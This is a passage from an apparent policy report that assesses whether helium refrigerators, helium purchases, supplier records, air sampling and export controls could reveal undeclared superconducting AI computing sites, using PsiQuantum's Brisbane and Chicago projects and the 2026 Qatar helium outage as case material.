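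### What outsiders could have learned if PsiQuantum had kept quiet

The table lists the main disclosures from both sites in order. The last column is a judgement about whether the same evidence would exist if the owner had announced nothing and paid for everything privately.

| Date | What outsiders could learn | Kind of source | Available without announcements or public money? |
|---|---|---|---|
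| April 2024 | The Brisbane project and its purpose | Government press release | No |
| August to November 2024 | Chicago's helium supplier, price, payment dates and substation | Tender and university board papers | No |
| Late 2024 | Appearance of the planned airport site | Company drawings | No |
| May 2025 | Brisbane's helium supplier, operating temperature and approximate plant area | Press releases, local news | No |
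| July 2025 | Brisbane's cost, builder and completion date | Industry participation filing | Possibly |
| From September 2025 | Construction in Chicago | Photographs, satellite images | Yes |
| February 2026 | The airport site was still empty | Local news, satellite images | Yes |
| May and June 2026 | The move to Petrie and the start of work | Press releases, satellite images | Only the building work |
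| Second half of 2027 (planned) | Arrival of the Brisbane helium plant | Deliveries, satellite images | Yes, if the equipment is outdoors or someone sees it arrive |

Almost everything that identifies these projects as cryogenic computing sites came from the company or from governments that were funding it. A private buyer would not have needed a public tender or a county grant, or faced senators' questions about taxpayers' money.

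The July 2025 filing might have existed even without the company's publicity, because it falls under the Australian Jobs Act. PsiQuantum's draft *Australian Industry Participation Plan Summary* (2025) gives the project's type as "Other productive facility" and lists 29 goods and services for the construction phase. Nearly all of them, from fencing to roofing, would suit any large building. From one entry, "Cryostat Compute Chamber Fabrication", a specialist would infer that somebody was planning to cool a computer. The list does not include the helium plant.

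The filing also gives 30 November 2030 as the completion date, whereas InnovationAus' *Govt left waiting for PsiQuantum planning application* reported that the company wanted the site running by the end of 2027. The dates may refer to different stages, but an analyst relying only on the publicity would have expected a finished computer far too early.

Satellite images alone would reveal very little in Brisbane so far. The first clear sign of a helium plant will probably be the tanks, cold boxes or compressors arriving in 2027, nearly three years after PsiQuantum ordered the plant. Until then, the work at Petrie could be mistaken for a warehouse or factory, and construction is not surprising in a precinct with a university campus, a planned technical college and venues for the 2032 Olympics.

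Images show what is happening at a site, which announcements may not. Anyone relying on PsiQuantum's plans would have watched the airport for about a year and a half, while a recent photograph would have shown that nobody was building there. But they could not have learned from the photograph that they should look in Petrie instead. An analyst who knew about the order would still have had to find out where Linde was going to send the plant.

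### Could an outsider tell a quantum computer from an AI machine?

An 18 kW refrigerator next to an unmarked building could serve either a quantum computer or a classical superconducting computer, since its size and temperature would fit both. At 2 kW of cooling per stack, as in the earlier estimate, it could cool nine of imec's stacks, which would have the computing capacity of about 180,000 H100s. An analyst who mistook such a machine for a quantum computer would overlook computing capacity equal to nearly a fifth of Abilene's.

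Conventional computing equipment is probably the most useful thing to look for. An AI machine needs room-temperature servers and storage, as well as a great deal of memory. Nine of imec's stacks would contain 1.8 petabytes of DRAM. A quantum computer has no obvious use for that much memory in its cold section, but it does need ordinary computers to control it and correct its errors, so servers alone would not identify an AI site. The two kinds of equipment may also share a building for commercial reasons. Information Age's *Sydney data centre gets world-first quantum computer* (2026) reports that the company Diraq will run a quantum computer alongside conventional servers in a Sydney data centre.

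An analyst with access to electricity records could subtract the helium plant's estimated use from the site's total. A large remainder would suggest a lot of conventional computing. In Chicago, two 18 kW refrigerators would use about 8 MW, and the planned substation could supply more than 40 times as much, enough for a large GPU data centre. But that difference need not indicate conventional computing, because IBM and other tenants will share the park and the substation's capacity indicates only potential use.

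The timing of electricity use might help a little. GPU clusters often draw more power while calculating than while waiting for data. In a superconducting machine, the liquid helium would absorb many such fluctuations before they reached the compressors, leaving a fairly steady load like that of a quantum computer. Room-temperature servers and memory might still produce a recognisable pattern, but nobody has a superconducting AI site to test this on.

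Network connections are weak evidence of whether a site is training an AI model, because an operator could train one at a single site without unusual links to the outside world. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), stored at 4 bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which a single 100-gigabit-per-second link could deliver in about 80 minutes. Very high traffic between several sites would be more suspicious, because it would suggest that they were sharing a training run. The optical fibre between PsiQuantum's cabinets would not help an observer tell the site from an AI facility, since it stays indoors and an AI machine could use fibre in the same way.

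An analyst who already suspected an AI project could easily mistake PsiQuantum's personnel and business ties for supporting evidence. Its chief executive, Victor Peng, once ran the data-centre GPU business at the chip company AMD. Nvidia is an investor, and its partnership with PsiQuantum includes optical technology for AI supercomputers. GlobalFoundries, which makes PsiQuantum's chips, is a conventional semiconductor manufacturer.

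Job advertisements have similar limits as evidence. In the Choose Brisbane interview, the technical director says that most of the technical workforce are engineers, software specialists and technicians rather than quantum physicists. A superconducting AI site would need many of the same people, including those who run the helium plant. Advertisements for experts in photonic chips or quantum error correction would be more useful for telling the two kinds of site apart, as would orders for photonic chips. Knowing who supplied the building and the refrigerator would not help, because the same companies could supply either kind of site.

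Independent testing would be much better evidence. Experts from DARPA, the US military's research agency, are due to evaluate PsiQuantum's Chicago test system directly. A completed machine that solved a problem no conventional computer could manage would also be persuasive. That result would establish that the site had a quantum computer, but would not rule out other equipment there. The park's shared plant will supply cooling to several organisations, so an inspector would also need to know how much cooling each tenant uses.

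People have disagreed about what the Chicago site is, even with so much public information about it. In August 2026, after residents rallied against the project, *Locals rally against Chicago quantum park; company commits to no data center* (Reed, 2026) reported that the company had committed not to build a data centre there. Three months later, *Illinois considers spending $1 billion in taxpayer money on data center* (Planetizen, 2026) described a quantum campus and data centre under construction. The disagreement may be partly about words, since a building full of quantum computers is arguably a data centre. An agreement that relied on such labels would need to define them precisely.

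### Fermilab and the spread of quantum sites

*Cold Power* (Procunier, 2026) presents the Chicago park as a new use for large cryogenic plants, most of which are at national laboratories. As more quantum sites are built, a helium plant could become a less reliable sign of a laboratory.

The SQMS Center at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, wants to use helium plants to cool whole quantum data centres. It works on superconducting qubits, which must be cooled to about 10 millikelvin, a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, according to the centre's *Large-Scale Cryogenics*. Researchers reach this temperature with dilution refrigerators, which absorb heat by mixing the isotopes helium-3 and helium-4. A commercial unit can remove only microwatts of heat at 10 millikelvin and has a cold space of a few tens of litres. The centre proposes connecting several quantum processors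 in a single facility, cooled by an energy-efficient system based on a liquid-helium plant. The plant would presumably do most of the cooling down to a few kelvin, and further stages would do the rest.

A site running superconducting logic at 4 K could have a helium plant that looks much like PsiQuantum's from outside. Dilution refrigerators need helium-3, a rare isotope, but this logic does not. Large purchases of helium-3 would therefore make quantum computing a more likely explanation. A lack of such purchases would be only weak evidence against it, since PsiQuantum's detectors run at liquid-helium temperature and do not need dilution refrigerators either.

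Fermilab's existing plants also show that a refrigerator can serve different purposes over its life. One plant, which provides 625 watts of cooling at 4.5 K, previously served a collider experiment and tests of magnets for another experiment. The SQMS Center now lists it among the facilities available for developing quantum data centres. An analyst's record of what a plant was built for can therefore go out of date without any visible change to the plant.

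### A worked example: one AI site among the look-alikes

A large helium plant can be a very good lead in a search for undeclared superconducting AI sites, even though it probably has nothing to do with AI. Suppose that exactly one such site exists and that it has a large helium plant. If there are 20 other large plants, in line with the rough worldwide count in the previous section, an analyst who picks one at random from a complete list has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of picking the AI site. If the list instead contained the AI site and 1,000 other buildings that use more than 10 MW, the chance would be about 0.1%.

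Now suppose the analyst learns that the chosen site has bought petabytes of memory, and that such a purchase is eight times as likely at an AI site as at any other site on the list. Bayes' rule gives:

Odds that it is the AI site = (1 ÷ number of other sites) × 8

With 20 other sites, the odds are 8 to 20, a probability of 29%. The table repeats the calculation for longer lists. All its inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

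| List the analyst starts from | Other sites | Chance for a random site | Chance after the memory purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings above 10 MW | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Large helium plants today | 20 | 5% | 29% |
| The same, plus 30 quantum sites | 50 | 2% | 14% |
| The same, plus 20 factories mistaken for helium plants | 70 | 1.4% | 10% |

The helium plant greatly shortens the search in every case, but none of these results would justify an accusation. The last row matters because ordinary industrial sites are so common. If analysts examined 2,000 sites with compressors, tanks and cooling towers, and mistook just 1% of them for helium plants, they would add 20 false leads. Recognising the equipment accurately may therefore matter as much as knowing how many real plants exist.

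The example also assumes that an AI site exists. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the 29% would fall to about 4%. On the other hand, an analyst would put known laboratories such as CERN at the bottom of the list and an unexplained private plant at the top, rather than choosing at random.

The number of sites to check also depends heavily on the size cutoff. The count of about 20 sites covers plants above 10 kW, while Linde alone has installed more than 500 cryogenic plants of various kinds and sizes. If imec's projections are right, even Fermilab's 625-watt refrigerator could cool computing hardware equal to roughly 6,000 to 13,000 H100s. That is close to the 10,000 at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing conventional data centres. Searching for helium plants that small would mean checking a much longer list.

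## Helium supply and the 2026 Qatar outage: could purchases reveal a facility?

A superconducting computing site would have to buy helium before it could start operating, and only a few companies sell it in bulk. Their sales records might lead a monitor to a site that satellite photographs had missed. How well this would work depends on how much helium the site needs and who can see the purchase. A war tested this market in 2026 by cutting off about a third of the world's helium supply.

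### From gas fields to insulated containers

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects in the same rock as natural gas. Most producers separate it while processing the gas, so they cannot quickly make more when the price rises. The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates in *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) that the world produced 190 million cubic metres (about 32,000 tonnes) in 2025. The United States produced 81 million cubic metres, Qatar 63 million, Russia 18 million and Algeria 11 million. USGS knows of no substitute for helium in cooling below about 17 K, so a computer that runs at 4 K could not switch to another coolant.

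The main sellers are industrial gas companies such as Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products. Linde and Air Liquide also build helium plants, so one company may know about both a customer's refrigerator and the gas that fills it. Most sales are under long-term contracts. The open spot market normally handles only about 2% of the trade, according to the consultant Phil Kornbluth, interviewed in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026).

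Helium usually travels long distances as a liquid in insulated containers, which cost about $1 million each and keep it cold for 35 to 48 days. After that, the helium warms and escapes as gas through relief valves. The containers CERN uses hold 4.5 tonnes, as Delprat, Bradu and colleagues (2024) report in *First results of the cryogenics operation from the LHC physics Run 3*. At that size, world output would fill about 7,000 containers a year, or 20 a day.

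The containers cannot hold helium for long, so the largest reserves are in underground caverns. In 2025, Linde opened one at Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet. That is about 14,000 tonnes, over 40% of a year's world production.

### The strikes on Ras Laffan

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. Qatar produces its helium at Ras Laffan, the world's largest plant for liquefied natural gas (LNG). On 2 March, after Iranian drone attacks, the state gas company stopped production there. Two days later it declared force majeure, a formal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from supplying customers. Iran hit the plant again on 18 and 19 March, and the company expected the damage to take years to repair. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf.

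The company said the damage would reduce its annual helium exports by 14%. That alone would have removed about 1,500 tonnes a year from world supply, or less than 5%. The loss reached a third because the undamaged part of the plant had also stopped and ships could not leave.

Kornbluth estimated that about 200 containers were stuck in the Middle East. If they were all full, they held 900 tonnes, roughly a month of Qatar's normal output. He expected the shortage to begin a few weeks later, because containers that had left before the war were still on their way to Asia. He expected it to be worst while sellers moved their remaining containers to other sources. South Korea, home to the two largest makers of memory chips, bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar.

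### Why chip factories kept running

Petroni and Orru reported in June, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, that chip production had continued normally despite fears of a shortage. Taiwan's TSMC expected no significant effect, and Infineon and STMicroelectronics in Europe reported none. Chipmakers had long-term contracts with several suppliers and kept stocks on site, and the gas companies could draw on helium stored in caverns. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply-chain analyst at Moody's, said the caverns held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year.

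He thought the main reason was money. Helium is a small part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers can outbid almost anyone else. Sellers also tend to put chip factories and hospitals first when they ration supplies. Less favoured buyers presumably bore most of the shortage.

Recovery has been slow. Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month* suggested in June that exports might soon return. But in August, *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) reported that few ships had managed to leave the Gulf since the war began. Russia's restrictions on helium exports and Ukraine's attacks on Russian energy sites reduced supply further. Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026) adds that China had also restricted exports.

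In October the Chinese news agency 财联社, in *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), reported that spot helium prices had tripled since the war began, to between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, and that helium production and shipping had partly resumed. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still described about 30% of world supply as cut off. That is Qatar's entire normal share, so the figure is probably too high if some production has restarted. One American chipmaker, Polar Semiconductor, said that one of its three suppliers was limiting deliveries, but there were no reports of factories closing.

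*QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (Cabral, 5 December 2026) reported that the damaged LNG units should restart by mid-2029. New sources will help only a little. MEED's *Oman LNG announces helium project* (2026) describes a planned plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year, less than a tenth of what Qatar produced in 2025.

### What outsiders could trace

During the outage, analysts could estimate how much helium each country had lost, but they didn't know the size of each buyer's remaining stock. Samsung and SK Hynix declined to answer Chan's questions about their stocks. SK Hynix had told Reuters that its inventory was sufficient, without giving a figure.

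Even the chip industry's total consumption is uncertain. Krugel puts its share of world demand at 10 to 15%, and Quinn-Barabanov puts it at about a quarter. The gap between 10% and 25% is 4,800 tonnes a year, enough to fill the LHC 35 times. Analysts working from public figures could not detect an extra buyer of a few tonnes.

The sellers know much more, because they keep records of contracts and past deliveries and must decide what each customer receives when they ration helium. A few deals also become public, such as Air Products' agreement in April to supply industrial gases to a Samsung factory in South Korea. A monitor with access to the largest gas companies' records could list every new customer who had taken a full container, although some sales go through local distributors.

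Governments may start to collect more of this information. The United States added helium to its list of critical materials on 23 October, partly because demand is growing faster than production, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing* (2026). McDermott and St. John report that the government will monitor helium more closely as a result (*US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, 2026). This monitoring may not include deliveries to individual customers.

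A shortage would probably not expose a superconducting site that was already running, because a closed system reuses its helium. But a new site would have to ask a seller for scarce helium without any record of past purchases. PsiQuantum may face this problem publicly when its Brisbane helium plant arrives.

### The LHC's helium and nitrogen

The LHC is an example of a very large helium user. *Lessons Learned About Helium Cooling of Large Cryogenic Systems* (Perin, 2025) puts the full inventory of the collider and its detectors at 136 tonnes, while CERN's *Giants for cryogenics* gave 130 tonnes in 2009. Delprat and colleagues use a figure of 150 tonnes for the operating stock, which probably includes a reserve. The 136 tonnes would fill 30 containers, but it is only 0.4% of annual world output, or about a day and a half of production.

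CERN has reduced its helium losses. Brodzinski, Claudet and colleagues (2017), in *LHC cryogenics*, report that the collider lost 13% of its inventory during the 2015 run. By 2022 it was losing about 11 tonnes a year (900 kilograms a month), or 7% of the operating stock.

Yet CERN needs seven containers, or 31.5 tonnes, in a normal year of operation. Most of this helium probably already belongs to CERN. When the collider stops each winter, operators empty the magnets, but the tanks on site have room for only 130 of the 150 tonnes. The other 20 tonnes usually go into outside storage and come back before the restart. Those 20 tonnes plus the year's losses add up to 31 tonnes, almost exactly seven containers.

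The same thing happens on a larger scale after a long shutdown. In 2020 CERN refilled the system with 83 tonnes of helium that it had stored elsewhere and 50 tonnes that it had newly bought. An observer who counted lorries at the gate would have overestimated the purchase by more than a factor of two.

Nitrogen deliveries are much easier to notice. CERN uses liquid nitrogen to cool the magnets to about 80 K, then uses helium to cool them further. Perin gives 11,500 tonnes, or 500 containers, for a full cooldown. CERN described five or six lorries a day during the first ten days of cooling one sector in 2014. Before the first cooldown, Johnston (2007) reported in *Let the cooling begin at the LHC* that CERN expected a lorry every hour for two weeks.

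The amount of nitrogen needed depends on how much metal has to be cooled. Each 4,500-tonne sector needs about 1,200 tonnes, or 270 kilograms per tonne of metal. If the cold part of a superconducting computer weighed 10 tonnes, it would need less than 3 tonnes of nitrogen, a small part of one lorry load.

Deliveries of nitrogen for everyday operation could be a clearer sign of a facility. If a 100 kW plant pre-cooled its helium with nitrogen at the same rate as SLAC's, it would use about 28 tonnes a day, more than one lorry load. Deliveries on that scale would stand out at an ordinary data centre, though not at a steelworks or a chemical plant. Some helium plants need no deliveries because they use no nitrogen or make their own.

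### First fill and make-up helium at a computing site

The LHC holds nearly 1 kilogram of helium for every watt of cooling at 4.5 K. A computer has no magnets to fill, so it should need far less. Inventories for plants without large magnets are hard to find, but two indirect estimates are possible:

- Van Weelderen's breakdown puts 5% of the LHC's helium in the refrigeration plants themselves. That is about 7 tonnes for 144 kW, or 0.05 kilograms per watt.
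- SLAC's accelerator uses superconducting cavities instead of a long chain of heavy magnets. Its tanks can store roughly 4.4 tonnes of gas and liquid for 36 kW of cooling, or 0.12 kilograms per watt. Storage capacity is only a stand-in for inventory, although at CERN the two are fairly close.

A superconducting equivalent of Abilene might need 100 kW of cooling, which at these ratios would take 5 to 12 tonnes of helium. Adding some liquid around the processors and a small reserve brings the range to about 5 to 15 tonnes, or roughly one to three containers. A site just under 10 MW, with 20 to 40 kW of cooling, would need 1 to 6 tonnes.

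Make-up helium is harder to estimate. A site with 10 tonnes would need 0.7 tonnes a year if it lost helium at the LHC's rate of 7% a year. But leaks may depend more on the number of compressors and valves than on the amount of helium. Each LHC plant loses 3 to 4 kilograms a day. At that rate, a 100 kW site, with the equivalent of five or six such plants, would lose about 7.5 tonnes a year, most of its inventory. This is probably too high, since the LHC's losses include helium that escapes from 27 kilometres of magnets and pipes.

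The table compares these amounts with those for other users. The figures for computing sites are this report's estimates, and the others come from the sources above, with volumes converted to tonnes.

| Helium | Tonnes | Containers of 4.5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| World production, 2025 | 32,000 a year | 7,100 a year |
| Qatar's production, 2025 | 10,700 a year | 2,400 a year |
| Chip industry, at 10 to 25% of world output | 3,200 to 8,000 a year | 700 to 1,800 a year |
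| MRI scanners in the United States | 1,300 a year | 290 a year |
| LHC, full inventory | 136 | 30 |
| LHC, losses in 2022 | 11 a year | 2 to 3 a year |
| 100 kW computing site, first fill | 5 to 15, once | 1 to 3, once |
| 100 kW computing site, make-up | 0.7 to 7.5 a year | Fewer than 2 a year |

Public figures for a single chip factory's helium purchases are also hard to find. If 1,000 factories shared the industry's helium equally, each would use 3 to 8 tonnes a year. In practice, the largest would use far more. So an ordinary factory may buy about as much every year as a superconducting computing site would buy once.

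MRI manufacturers buy more helium than a computing site would. A conventional hospital scanner holds roughly 0.2 tonnes of liquid helium, so a company that filled 1,000 a year would need 200 tonnes, plus whatever boils off. Balloons and airships also use more than a computing site would. Lifting gas accounts for 17% of American helium consumption, or 10 tonnes every two and a half days.

The cost of helium would not discourage a serious buyer. Ten tonnes would have cost about $700,000 at the American base price in 2025, and $1.3 million to $2.6 million at the spot prices of October 2026. By comparison, the two refrigeration systems for Chicago's quantum park cost $77 million.

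The supplier is therefore most likely to notice a first fill. A delivery of one or more full containers to a new customer with no hospital, factory or laboratory would be unusual. Make-up purchases would be far less distinctive, because many laboratories and workshops might buy 0.7 tonnes a year.

### What customs records can show

US customs officials classify argon separately but put all other rare gases, including helium, under code 2804.29. A shipment under that code could therefore contain neon, krypton or xenon, but a large one is probably helium. USGS estimates that the United States imported 8 million cubic metres of helium in 2025 and only about 0.14 million of the other three gases combined, so helium made up about 98% of the volume.

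The bigger problem is that trade statistics usually show countries and totals, not final users. Even a detailed shipping record might name only the gas company that imported the container. A single site's first fill would also be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in trade. American helium imports fell from 12 million cubic metres in 2024 to 8 million in 2025, a drop of nearly 700 tonnes, or at least 45 times the estimated first fill.

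Customs records don't cover helium that stays in its country of origin. The United States consumed 51 million cubic metres in 2025, far more than it imported, so an American site could easily run on domestic gas. Customs data would be more informative in a country that produces no helium and has few large users. There, an unexplained 10-tonne rise in imports might at least prompt an inspector to ask the importer where the helium went.

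### Could instruments detect leaked helium downwind?

Helium leaking from a plant mixes into air that already contains about 5.24 parts per million (ppm) helium. Because this background is almost the same everywhere, a small local increase is easier to recognise. The estimate below is this report's own and depends on assumed values for the weather and the instruments.

The make-up range of 0.7 to 7.5 tonnes a year corresponds to a steady leak of 0.022 to 0.24 grams a second. The higher rate would fill a party balloon every ten seconds or so. For a leak near the ground, a standard formula gives the extra helium along the centre of the plume:

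Extra concentration = Q ÷ (π × u × σy × σz)

Q is the volume of helium that escapes each second, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz describe how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. The higher leak rate is about 1.4 litres a second. In a wind of 3 metres a second over open country, σy is about 76 metres and σz is 38 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre. The extra helium concentration there is 0.0014 ÷ (π × 3 × 76 × 38), or about 52 parts per billion, which is 1% of the background.

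| Distance downwind | Increase over background, 0.24 g/s | Increase over background, 0.022 g/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 65% | 6% |
| 1 km | 1% | 0.09% |
| 10 km | 0.03% | 0.003% |

Suppose a portable instrument can detect a 1% increase and a laboratory can detect 0.01% by comparing bottled air with a reference sample. The portable instrument would detect the larger leak from up to a kilometre away and the smaller one from a few hundred metres. The laboratory could detect the larger leak at 10 kilometres and the smaller one at 1 kilometre. Either method would require drying the air first or measuring helium relative to nitrogen, because water vapour can dilute a sample by 2 or 3%.

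The formula simplifies how real leaks behave. Delprat and colleagues' record of LHC losses includes purges, maintenance stops and a power failure as well as normal operation, so much of a year's helium may escape in short bursts. The plume is also narrow. At 1 kilometre from the source, most of it passes within about 150 metres of the centre line, so an observer on the wrong road would measure ordinary air. Nearby buildings can stir the air and weaken the signal close to the source.

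Air sampling could therefore help check whether a suspected site uses helium, but it would be a poor way to search a country. Someone would have to take samples just downwind of every candidate building. A positive result could also come from a hospital, a welding shop or natural gas, which often contains a little helium. If the gas contained 0.02% helium, a 25 MW gas-fired generator would release about 0.06 grams of helium a second, which is within the range estimated for the helium plant.

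## Buying a helium refrigerator: suppliers, lead times and export controls

Suppliers build large helium plants to order, so a buyer must give one its requirements years before equipment reaches the site. Sales records could therefore point to a superconducting computing site earlier than satellite photographs could. But governments do not collect these records systematically, and the newest export controls on cryogenic equipment apply to much smaller machines.

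### Who can build one

The two established suppliers are Linde, whose Swiss subsidiary makes the plants, and Air Liquide of France. Linde Engineering calls itself one of "very few companies worldwide" with the necessary expertise. Air Liquide's *Tailored helium refrigerators* describes custom plants from 1 to 25 kW at 4.5 K and lists CERN, ITER and SLAC as customers. A superconducting equivalent of Abilene would need four 25 kW refrigerators, one more than ITER has, and either company would remember an order that large.

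Chinese manufacturers are catching up. Fullcryo, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sells helium refrigerators. The record Chinese system announced in October would provide roughly 4.5 kW at 4.5 K. It is hard to find public information about how many large plants Chinese companies have delivered, and to whom.

### CERN's order for two refrigerators

CERN ordered two refrigerators of about 14 kW each because its LHC upgrade will produce more collisions, which will heat the magnets more. Most of the dates below come from *Two new Helium Refrigerators for the LHC accelerator upgrade (HL-LHC) at CERN* (Monneret, Claudet and colleagues, 2023), and the compressors' arrival date comes from a later CERN announcement.

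| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | Market survey to find qualified companies |
| Early 2021 | Feasibility studies with Air Liquide and Linde |
| Late 2021 to mid-2022 | Tender, extended because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine |
| September 2022 | Buildings for the compressors and cold boxes already standing |
| July 2023 | Preliminary design 60% complete |
| September 2025 | First six compressor units arrive |
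| 2026 | Planned commissioning and performance tests |

CERN's contract runs for three and a half years, and the whole process takes about six. A computing site might get its plant sooner, because CERN's refrigerators also have to cool helium to 1.9 K, using equipment that must fit into a cavern at the bottom of an 80-metre shaft. Chicago's quantum park allowed 18 months for delivery of its first plant, while PsiQuantum expects to wait nearly three years for its plant in Brisbane. Two to four years from first enquiry to working plant seems a reasonable estimate for a private buyer.

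CERN's compressor buildings stood for three years before the first compressors arrived. An analyst with overhead imagery could have measured the halls but would have had to guess what was going into them, which the suppliers knew by early 2021.

They also knew how much cooling CERN wanted at each temperature. The new refrigerators carry about three-quarters of their load at around 2 K and almost none at 4.5 K. A superconducting computer would need the reverse, so the specification could help a monitor distinguish it from an accelerator of this kind, though probably not from a quantum computer like PsiQuantum's.

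CERN included the cost of ten years' electricity when comparing bids, as it had for the LHC's earlier refrigerators, so bidders had to guarantee how much power their machines would use. A monitor with access to the contract would have far better figures for cooling and electricity than an analyst could get by measuring cooling towers. But the supplier may never see what the plant is cooling. At CERN, the final performance test will use built-in heaters instead of the magnets.

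### Estimating the price

The best public price for plants of this size is from Chicago's quantum park, at $77 million for two refrigeration systems plus $22 million for extras such as construction and spare parts. If each system provides about 18 kW, as SLAC's do, a refrigerator of that size costs about $38.5 million.

Engineers often scale such prices with a power law:

Cost of new plant = known cost × (new capacity ÷ known capacity)^0.6

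The exponent is below 1 because doubling a plant's capacity does not double the steel, machining or design work. Published formulas for helium refrigerators take the same form, with exponents of about 0.6 to 0.7. A 25 kW refrigerator would cost 38.5 × (25 ÷ 18)^0.6, or about $47 million. Four would cost $188 million, or roughly $240 million if the extras added the same proportion as in Chicago. A site just under 10 MW, with 20 to 40 kW of cooling, would need one or two refrigerators, costing $40 million to $80 million in total before extras.

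These are rough estimates based on a single purchase, but electricity costs provide a check. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, ten years of electricity for a 100 kW plant would cost about $140 million. That is roughly the same as the purchase price, as it was at the LHC.

### The people who run it

Trained cryogenics staff are scarce. Ben Hansen, who directs Fermilab's Cryogenic Technology Division, says in the Chicago Quantum Exchange's *Staying cool* that only a few universities teach any cryogenics and that most people learn on the job, often at national laboratories. Fermilab mostly hires people early in their careers and trains them itself. A new operator in a hurry would probably have to recruit from laboratories or plant suppliers. Former colleagues would notice if several experienced engineers left for the same unknown employer.

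However, the number of specialists could be small. Plant operators and technicians generally need only a high school diploma or a two-year degree, while the engineers who design and manage the system need more education. Automation also reduces the work. Air Liquide's *Helium refrigeration around 4.5 K* describes plants that start, run and stop automatically, so staff can work ordinary daytime hours instead of covering three shifts.

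Quantum companies are recruiting the same people, and the Chicago Quantum Exchange expects demand for them in Illinois, Wisconsin and Indiana to grow rapidly over the next decade. Departures like these will therefore become more common.

### US export controls and the gap above them

The United States introduced controls on cryogenic cooling equipment on 6 September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) put the equipment under export control classification number (ECCN) 3A904, with the stated aim of covering systems used to develop larger quantum computers. Exporters need a licence for every destination unless an exception applies, such as the one for trade with countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The bureau presumes approval for a group of mostly allied countries and denial for others, including China and Russia.

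In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected several errors in the rule without changing 3A904. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed the same thresholds in August 2026. The table compares them with older controls on cooling equipment.

| US control | Equipment covered | Would it cover a turbine-based plant with 100 kW at 4.5 K? |
|---|---|---|
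| 3A904.a | Systems that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 K for more than 48 hours | No; such a plant cannot reach 0.1 K on its own |
| 3A904.b | Two-stage pulse-tube cryocoolers that can stay below 4 K and provide at least 1.5 watts at or below 4.2 K | No; it is a different kind of machine |
| 1B231.b.1 | Helium or hydrogen refrigerators for tritium plants that remove more than 150 watts at 23 K or below | Only if it was for a tritium plant |
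| 1B232 | Turbines with an outlet at 35 K or below, designed for at least 1,000 kg of hydrogen an hour | No, if its turbines were designed only for helium |
| 1B999.d | Freon and chilled-water systems of at least 29.3 kW | No |

Entry 3A904.a describes dilution refrigerators. Entry 3A904.b covers pulse-tube coolers, small machines that make helium gas expand and contract in a tube, with no moving parts at the cold end. An exporter needs a licence or an exception to ship a 1.5-watt pulse-tube cooler, but 3A904 does not apply to a helium plant with more than 60,000 times the cooling power. The plant might be covered if it were sold as the first stage of a complete quantum cooling system, since 3A904.a refers to systems. Sanctions or rules about particular buyers could also block a sale.

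The tritium control is the closest existing model for a rule on helium plants. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, and the plants that handle it may need refrigerators to separate or purify it. The US Department of Energy's *HRP Job Aid Cooling Equipment*, a guide for officials who have to recognise this equipment, lists the features to look for, which are a compression station, an oil removal unit, gas and liquid storage tanks, and insulated distribution lines. An inspector could use almost the same list at a superconducting computing site. However, the guide also includes a question about whether the equipment or facility has ever produced tritium, because the control depends on what the refrigerator is for and would not cover the same machine at a data centre.

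The September 2024 rule could affect the computer more than its refrigerator. ECCN 3A901 covers CMOS chips designed to work at 4.5 K or below, which would include silicon memory or interface circuits placed beside superconducting processors. It would not cover memory designed only for 77 K, such as the memory in imec's design.

Customs codes are no more specific. The Harmonized System, the international classification of traded goods, has a code for machinery that liquefies air or other gases (8419.60) and another for miscellaneous refrigerating equipment (8418.69). A helium cold box could plausibly go under either, along with much ordinary industrial machinery. Customs officers might record the compressors and heat exchangers under other codes if they were shipped separately.

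### Rules where the plants are made

European rules matter more than American ones for this equipment, because Linde and Air Liquide build large plants in Switzerland and France. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) covers goods with both civilian and military uses. An update that took effect on 15 November 2025 added cryogenic cooling systems, quantum computers and chips designed for cryogenic temperatures, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. In Britain, the 2024 *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* introduced controls on some of the same technology, including electron microscopes for copying chip designs.

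These controls probably have the same gap, because countries qualify for the US exception by adopting equivalent technical parameters and so have a reason to copy the American thresholds. Air Liquide's standard plants carry pressure-equipment markings for the United States, Japan and China, which suggests that the company sees all three as ordinary markets.

### How the supplier base compares with AI chips

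Proposals to track AI chips depend on the chips being made in only a few places. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In the worst case, governments could halt production at these firms.

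Helium plants also come from few suppliers, and they are much easier to count than AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, whereas there may be only 20 to 40 refrigerators above 10 kW. The refrigerators are also harder to divert than chips, which fit in a suitcase, because the manufacturer would notice if a buyer diverted a 60-tonne cold box.

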